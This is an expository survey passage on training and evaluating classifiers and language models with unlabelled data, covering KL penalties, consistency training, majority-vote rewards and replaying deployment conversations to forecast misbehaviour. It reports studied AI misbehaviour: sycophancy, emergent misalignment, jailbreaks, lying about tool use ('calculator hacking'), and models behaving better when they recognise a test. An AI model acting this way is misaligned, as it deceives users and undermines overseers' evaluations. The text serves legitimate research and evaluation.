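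This works if the gap between the groups is in nearly the same place in both domains. For example, suppose cats in the source domain have feature values around −2 and dogs around 2, so the best boundary is at 0. If the other domain has groups around −1.5 and 2.5, the middle of its gap is at 0.5, which is still a good boundary. If its groups are around 0 and 4, the middle of the gap is at 2, and a boundary there would misclassify half of the source dogs.

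Saberi and colleagues analyse two classes that follow bell-shaped distributions with $d$ features, using $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled inputs. Ignoring constant factors, their error bound is better than the usual bound for standard training if the distance between the domains is at most $d/n$ and $m$ is at least $n^2/d$. With 200 features and 40 labels, these thresholds are 5 and 8. With 10,000 labels, they are 0.02 and 500,000. As the number of labels grows, the unlabelled data must therefore be closer and more numerous to improve the bound.

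In this theory, it also takes many unlabelled inputs to replace each label, even without a shift. With 200 features, 2,000 labels and 200 million unlabelled inputs would be as useful as 20,000 labels for getting within 0.1 of the best possible error, again ignoring constant factors.

The simulated results were much better than these figures suggest. With 10 labels and 200 features, 10,000 unlabelled inputs from the same distribution raised accuracy from 59% to 82%, and 10,000 from a shifted distribution raised it to 81%. A model with 10,000 labels reached 83%.

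A test with real images used labelled slides of colon tissue and unlabelled slides of lymph nodes. Both sets contained normal and tumour tissue.

| Labelled colon images | Accuracy without unlabelled data | Unlabelled lymph-node images | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 2,000 | 81% |
| 50 | 82% | 3,000 | 87% |
| 300 | 87% | 8,000 | 90% |
| 32,000 | 94% | | |

The theory bounds the error in the source domain, here colon tissue, and the experiments include no separate test on a shifted target. The results therefore support using data from other domains when labels are scarce, but they do not show that the method would help a hospital move a model to a new kind of scanner.

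### Choosing checkpoints without target inputs

A label-free score that ranks checkpoints perfectly for another camera may still rank them wrongly for the target. In Hanson and Jha's study of gut images, the best network on the German data ranked only fifth on the Delhi data.

Unrelated images have no correct label in the task, so there is no accuracy to estimate. One could still prefer the checkpoint that is least confident about them, on the grounds that a good model should be unsure about things it has never learned. But the result depends on which unrelated images the developer happens to use:

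| Average confidence | Red and blue triangles | Grey ovals and rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint that sorts by colour | 90% | 50% |
| Checkpoint that sorts by shape | 50% | 90% |

This score picks the checkpoint that sorts by shape when the unrelated images are triangles, and the one that sorts by colour when they are grey ovals and rectangles. It relies on OAT's assumption that the model should not use a feature found in unrelated images. Choosing the checkpoint that agrees most with the others is no safer, because nine checkpoints that sort by colour would also outvote one that sorts by shape on red and blue triangles.

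Lee, Park et al. and Pagliardini et al. used unrelated data in training but did not test whether scores on such data predict a checkpoint's accuracy in the target domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* provides indirect evidence against selecting models for low confidence on unrelated data. In its experiments, outlier exposure, which trains a model to have low confidence on unrelated images, gave lower accuracy on shifted inputs than standard training. Selecting for low confidence would therefore tend to favour the less accurate model.

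Unrelated data are better suited to choosing a detector, because the developer knows that every unrelated image is strange and so in effect has labels. Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ this way, using validation images that included random noise, averages of two images, and images cut into 16 squares and rearranged. The chosen values still worked well in the final tests, which used other kinds of strange image.

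Unrelated data may help a developer select for target accuracy by showing which checkpoints behave differently. Suppose 320 checkpoints have the same source accuracy but fall into two groups that label most unrelated images differently. The developer could keep one or two from each group and compare them on a few labelled target images once the new camera or hospital supplies some. D-BAT's results suggest that such differences can matter in the target domain, because training a second model to disagree with the first about the digits 5 to 9 produced one that was far more accurate on the digits 0 to 4.

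But checkpoints can also disagree about unrelated images without having learned different rules. Two checkpoints that both sort by shape may agree on every circle and square but label triangles differently by chance. Conversely, a checkpoint that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape may both be uncertain about photographs of cats, and a developer who saw only their outputs on those photographs would have no reason to keep both.

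## Unlabelled prompts for training and assessing language models

The input to a language model is a *prompt*, such as a question, a document to summarise or a conversation that ends with a user's message. A prompt is unlabelled if it has no reference answer and no human judgement of any answer. Companies that run chatbots collect millions of such prompts. A news article has many good summaries, unlike a picture of an animal, which has one correct label. The missing label may therefore be a written answer, a choice between two answers, or a judgement of whether an answer breaks a rule.

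Language models can be underspecified in the same way as image classifiers. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Some training examples asked for the answer, and others proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answers were always correct, so two rules fit these examples:

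| Prompt | In the training data? | Rule 1: check the answer | Rule 2: agree with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 6 the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18? | yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is 4 the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18? | no | No | Yes |

Training made the model better at maths but also more *sycophantic*, meaning that it confirmed more of users' wrong claims. This happened even with claims about capital cities and medicine, though less often than in maths. Unlabelled prompts with wrong proposals would have shown that the two rules disagree, but not which one the developers wanted.

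### Staying close to a reference model

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a new task. To limit side effects, developers can penalise the model for changing its behaviour on other prompts. They keep a copy from before fine-tuning as a *reference model* and compare the two on a set $U$ of extra prompts:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

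$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Suppose the reference model rejects a false claim with probability 0.9. The penalty is 0.04 if the fine-tuned model rejects it with probability 0.8, and 0.51 if that probability falls to 0.5. Calculating the penalty doesn't require the correct answer, so the prompts can be unlabelled. But the penalty preserves whatever the reference model does, including its mistakes.

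Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly uses the same penalty. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on language-model training that the model maximises a learned reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference.

Azarbal and colleagues compared this KL penalty with six other methods on the maths task and in a second setting, where a model learned from examples of harmful medical advice. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The aim was a model that gives bad advice only about medicine, as a test of whether training can change one behaviour without changing others. Every method could use a small set of extra examples of good behaviour.

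Simply adding these examples to the medical training data made the model's general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved its general behaviour, but the model learned less of the task. The KL penalty and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, achieved the best trade-off. No method avoided the trade-off entirely.

The KL penalty probably beat simple mixing because a model can learn to reproduce 300 particular answers and still change its behaviour on other prompts. The penalty is a much stronger constraint because it compares all of the model's predicted probabilities with those of a reference that already behaves well. In the maths setting, however, the best result came from *gradient projection*, which removes the part of each training step that lies along the gradient of the loss on the extra examples. The KL penalty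 was also promising there, but results varied widely across the six runs of each method.

All the data in this study came with answers, though not every method trained on them:

| Data | Labels | Use of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Harmful answers | Training targets for every method |
| Maths problems and proposed solutions | Correct answers and confirmations | Training targets for every method |
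| About 300 general requests | Good answers, paired with worse ones for DPO | Targets for mixing, gradient projection and DPO, but not for the KL penalty |
| False claims about capital cities | Corrections | Targets for mixing and gradient projection, but not for the KL penalty |

The study therefore suggests that unlabelled prompts could work with a KL penalty, but Azarbal and colleagues did not test a large unlabelled collection. The choice of prompts also matters. When they varied the subject of the extra examples in the maths setting, only examples about common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about common divisors, so developers have to guess where side effects will appear.

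### Consistency across rewordings

*Consistency training* uses the model's own answer to one version of a prompt as the label for another version. For a plain prompt $x$ and an altered version $\tilde x$, the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid\tilde x),\qquad \hat y\sim p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x).$$

For example, $x$ may be the question "What is the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18?", and $\tilde x$ may be the same question with a note that the user believes the answer is 4. If the model answers 6 to $x$, it learns to answer 6 to $\tilde x$ too. FixMatch does something similar with altered copies of an image.

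Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They compared a version that trains the model on its own answers with one that makes its internal activations similar for both prompts. Both reduced sycophancy, but training on answers worked better against *jailbreaks*, which are rewordings that get a model to fulfil requests it would normally refuse.

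The method assumes that altering the prompt should not change the answer and that the answer to the plain prompt is good. A user's opinion about a divisor is irrelevant, but a user's penicillin allergy should change the answer to a question about antibiotics. Someone has to make this distinction when constructing the prompts, just as someone has to choose the image alterations in contrastive pretraining.

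### Pseudo-labels from another model

A second language model can also supply the missing answers. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied a shift from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles. They had a 70-billion-parameter teacher model summarise the news articles, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those summaries. The table gives the *win rate*, the percentage of cases in which a third language model preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one.

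| Training data | Reddit posts (source) | News articles (target) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Human summaries of Reddit posts | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Human summaries of news articles | 66.2 | 54.9 |
| Teacher's summaries of news articles | 95.7 | 83.4 |

The teacher's summaries were far more useful than human ones by this measure, and training on a tenth of them worked as well as training on all of them. But the win rate on Reddit posts also rose by 36 points, although the teacher had summarised only news articles. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from imitating a stronger model whose style the judge favoured, rather than from adapting to news. Training on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts would have separated the two effects, but Karouzos and colleagues did not include that comparison. They also did no large-scale human evaluation.

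*Preference tuning* trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Karouzos and colleagues paired each teacher summary with a human one and marked the teacher's as better. Three methods that used these pairs had target win rates between 78.5% and 83.0%, so using the pairs was no better than simple imitation.

The pseudo-labels also made the outputs much less varied. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning. The score was 0.30 for a model trained on human summaries from both domains, and 0.06 to 0.07 for models that used the teacher's preferences without reinforcement learning.

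The teacher can also be weaker than the student. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in 2023 as *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. A small model labelled the training prompts, and a larger one learned from those labels. An additional confidence loss let the larger model overrule its teacher:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f(x),\hat y_{\text{weak}}\big)+\alpha\,\ell\big(f(x),\hat y_{\text{strong}}\big),$$

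where $\hat y_{\text{strong}}$ is the larger model's own prediction, turned into a definite answer. This helps if the larger model is right when it confidently disagrees, and entrenches its error otherwise. Lang, Huang and Li, in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some weak labels harm the stronger model, and proposed using them selectively.

### Agreement as a substitute for correctness

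A language model can give different answers to the same question when it samples its response at random. If 70% of its responses give the answer 12, a second response agrees with a first answer of 12 with probability 0.7. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use this agreement in place of correct labels:

1. The model answers each unlabelled question twice.
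2. A simple classifier learns to predict from the first response whether the second will agree.
3. On other unlabelled questions, a second step adjusts the classifier's scores to match the observed rate of agreement.
4. In use, the model answers once, and the adjusted score serves as its confidence.

One pair of responses gives a poor estimate of the agreement rate for a single question, but averaging over many questions with similar scores gives a good one. The table shows the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The confidence from token probabilities is an average over the words and word fragments of the response.

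| Source of the confidence | Maths | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 10.2 | 29.3 |
| Agreement on questions from another dataset | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Agreement on questions from the target dataset | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Correct answers for the target dataset | 3.8 | 6.4 |

For maths, unlabelled target questions were almost as good as labelled ones, while unlabelled questions from another dataset barely helped. For general questions, both kinds of unlabelled data helped, but labels were clearly better. The method calibrates confidence to agreement rather than correctness, so it gives high confidence to a model that repeats the same mistake.

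The same signal can serve as a reward. In test-time reinforcement learning (Zuo et al., 2025), a model answers each unlabelled question many times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and every response that matches it earns a reward. The method more than doubled one maths model's score on a difficult school competition. Other researchers rewarded the model's confidence directly.

A majority vote can be right even if most responses are wrong. If 30% of the responses give the correct answer and the rest are spread over dozens of errors, the correct answer still wins, and training on the majority answer raises its share. But if 30% give the correct answer and 40% share one error, training strengthens the error. Suppose half of a model's responses to 100 questions are correct, and the correct answer is the most common one for 70 of the questions. Training can then raise the model's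 accuracy from 50% to 70%. Any further gain must come from what it learns on one question changing the vote on another.

Not all of the gains come from the votes. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), rewarding majority-vote answers raised one maths model's score on a set of competition problems by about 27 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29, and random rewards raised it by 21. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so they must have brought out an ability that the model already had. They often failed to help models from other families.

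Longer training can also reduce accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues found in 2025 that accuracy under majority-vote rewards first rose and then collapsed, as the model learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right. A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the full reward, because its answers always agree. The reward keeps rising during such a collapse, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. Entropy has the same problem when it is used to score models trained to minimise it.

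### Predicting success on a new task

Developers may want to know whether a model can do a task before they pay for any labels. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, studied this question on 316 tasks from 31 tables of data about subjects such as income, diabetes and flight delays. Given each row as text and no training examples, a language model estimated the probability of an outcome. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that it scores a random row with the outcome higher than a random row without it; guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

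The best simple predictor of the AUC was the standard deviation of the model's probabilities over the unlabelled rows. This is zero if the model gives every person the same probability, and so cannot distinguish between them, and 0.4 if it gives half of them 0.1 and the other half 0.9. On the 31 main tasks, the standard deviation accounted for 60.5% of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o and 27% for a small Llama model. For GPT-4o-mini, tasks with a standard deviation of at least 0.4 had an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for all tasks.

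Two alternatives worked less well. Asking the models to rate their own skill at a task was less informative for GPT-4o and useless for the smaller models. Testing a model on other columns of the same table, where the answers were known, also predicted its performance on a new task poorly. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUC was between tables, and the rest was between tasks on the same table. Labels for a closely related task may therefore be less useful than unlabelled data for the right one.

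The standard deviation has the same weakness as average confidence. If a model gives 0.9 to everyone who should get 0.1, and 0.1 to everyone who should get 0.9, the standard deviation is still 0.4, but the AUC falls from 1 to 0. Ren and colleagues recommend the measure only for screening out unpromising tasks. They also compared tasks for a given model, so their results do not show that the measure can be used to choose between models for a given task.

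Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, propose a score based on a model's internal features. *Representation dispersion* is the average distance between the features $h_i$ of $N$ texts,

$$\bar D=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}\right).$$

Li and colleagues used correct answers to assemble groups of 100 questions on which a model had a known accuracy. Dispersion was generally higher in groups the model answered more accurately. The table shows this for three Llama models on a set of reading questions.

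| Parameters | Dispersion, all answers wrong | Dispersion, all answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| 3 billion | 0.101 | 0.126 |
| 8 billion | 0.066 | 0.089 |

Within each row, the score rises with accuracy, as it should. Comparing scores between models is badly misleading, because the smallest model has a higher dispersion when it gets everything wrong than the largest has when it gets everything right. The score can therefore help a developer find subjects that are difficult for one model, but not choose among these three models. Dispersion also cannot be calculated for a single question, so the developer must first sort the questions into groups.

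Li and colleagues rank models with a different score, which measures distances between the numbers that a model stores for particular words or symbols, such as digits for maths or keywords for code. The ranking can therefore differ between kinds of task. But the score uses no prompts, so it cannot reflect a shift in the prompts for the same task. The score was tested on maths problems with eight Qwen models of three sizes, and it correctly ranked the models within each size. Li and colleagues report a perfect ranking across sizes too, but the distances they list give the highest score to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and an accuracy of 83.9%. The best of the eight reached 93.9%, so the selection gap was ten points.

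The score also had a rank correlation of 0.90 with maths accuracy across 30 checkpoints from one training run. But accuracy generally improved during that run, so ranking the checkpoints by number of training steps might have worked about as well.

### Replaying deployment conversations

A new chatbot has no target data before its release, because nobody has talked to it yet. Conversations with its predecessor are the closest substitute. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used them as follows:

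1. They picked random user messages from conversations with the old model, and kept each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. Another language model, the *grader*, checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The share of replies that the grader flagged was the forecast for each kind.
5. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

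They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information before the analysis. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Old model | Forecast for the new model | New model in use |
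|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

("Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information.)

The researchers' preregistered main test was whether the forecasts beat the assumption that nothing would change. On average they did not, although they did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts were more useful where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change assumption in eight of 11 such cases.

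Knowing which model misbehaves less often matters more when choosing between two models. Williams and colleagues compared their method, replaying conversations, with a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three releases, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 16. Among the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying was correct for 12 and the difficult prompts for 7. A representative sample of ordinary prompts therefore predicted the direction of change better than prompts selected for being difficult.

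Changes in what users wrote caused only part of the error. Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment, which removes that shift, and found that most of the largest errors remained. These errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as in how tools behaved. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking.

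Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These are other-domain data, in the terms used for images. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

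Replaying is harder when a model acts as an agent, because each step depends on what its tools returned earlier. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, the code as it was at the time and a database of earlier tool outputs. A model asked to tell a real recording from a simulated one chose the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the imitating model lacked these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

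Another advantage of real prompts is that they don't look like a test. A language model asked to identify evaluations flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of the cases in six groups of conventional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, conventional evaluations will underestimate its misbehaviour.

### Errors of the grader

The conversations provide users' prompts and the new model generates replies to them, but the grader has to label whether each reply is acceptable. Since the same grader labels the replies before and after release, an accurate forecast shows only that the grader's labels were predictable, not that they were correct.

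Suppose that 10 in 100,000 replies contain a certain violation. The grader catches eight of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other replies, which adds 50. It then reports 58 violations both before and after release. The forecast looks perfect, but the reported rate is almost six times the true one. If the two error rates were known, the correction from label shift would recover the true rate:

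$$\frac{0.00058-0.0005}{0.8-0.0005}\approx0.0001.$$

But measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.05% takes a lot of human labels. Among 10,000 acceptable replies, the grader would wrongly flag about five, but could easily flag three or seven by chance. Deception is especially hard to grade, because the grader often depends on the model's written reasoning to reveal its intent.

Rare failures may not appear in a sample. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one.

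Users' reactions are another source of imperfect labels. OpenAI describes using language models to find conversations where the user's mood gets worse. These are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. This narrows the search for violations, but users may dislike a justified refusal or welcome a false confirmation.

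### Which behaviour developers want

These methods matter for *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system behave as people intend. Two models may behave alike on all the training prompts and in every test, but differently once deployed. Running both on the same deployment conversations shows where they differ. As in CoinRun, a person must then decide which model behaves as intended, because the comparison does not show this.

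Two models can differ because of training data that developers would not normally compare. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained models on artificial documents that discuss how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values depending on which documents they were trained on. Prompts from users could reveal that difference, but a developer would still have to decide which values are right.

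One can object that language models have already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including many explanations of why lying and flattery are bad. If a model has already learned what people want from this text, it may only need further training to use what it learned, and unlabelled prompts could be enough for that. The KL penalty, consistency training and graders all rely on this idea.

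The evidence partly supports it. Azarbal and colleagues counted a false confirmation as sycophantic only if the model gave the right answer when asked plainly. In these cases, the model could answer correctly but still agreed with users who were wrong. Knowledge alone therefore does not ensure good behaviour, but the model had knowledge that consistency training could use. The agreement results provide similar support for maths, where a model's most common answer is usually a good guide to the correct one. They are weaker for general questions, and a grader may make the same errors as the model it judges.

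Williams and colleagues also examined whether a language model can find misbehaviour that nobody has described to it. In a retrospective test, their automated audit of replayed conversations would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is the best evidence that a model can recognise unwanted behaviour by itself, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

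Knowledge of what people generally want is not enough when developers want something unusual. In the medical experiment, the intended model gives bad advice on one subject only, which no reference model or majority vote would suggest. General knowledge is also not enough for ordinary policy decisions. Two companies may reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss a user's legal case, and a pretrained model's training data includes arguments for both positions.

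In such cases, unlabelled prompts can still reduce how many decisions people must make. Azarbal and colleagues suggest training a model to find several solutions and choosing among them afterwards, as DivDis does, though they have not tested this. To choose between the two rules about common divisors, a developer would need to judge only one reply to a user who proposes a wrong answer.
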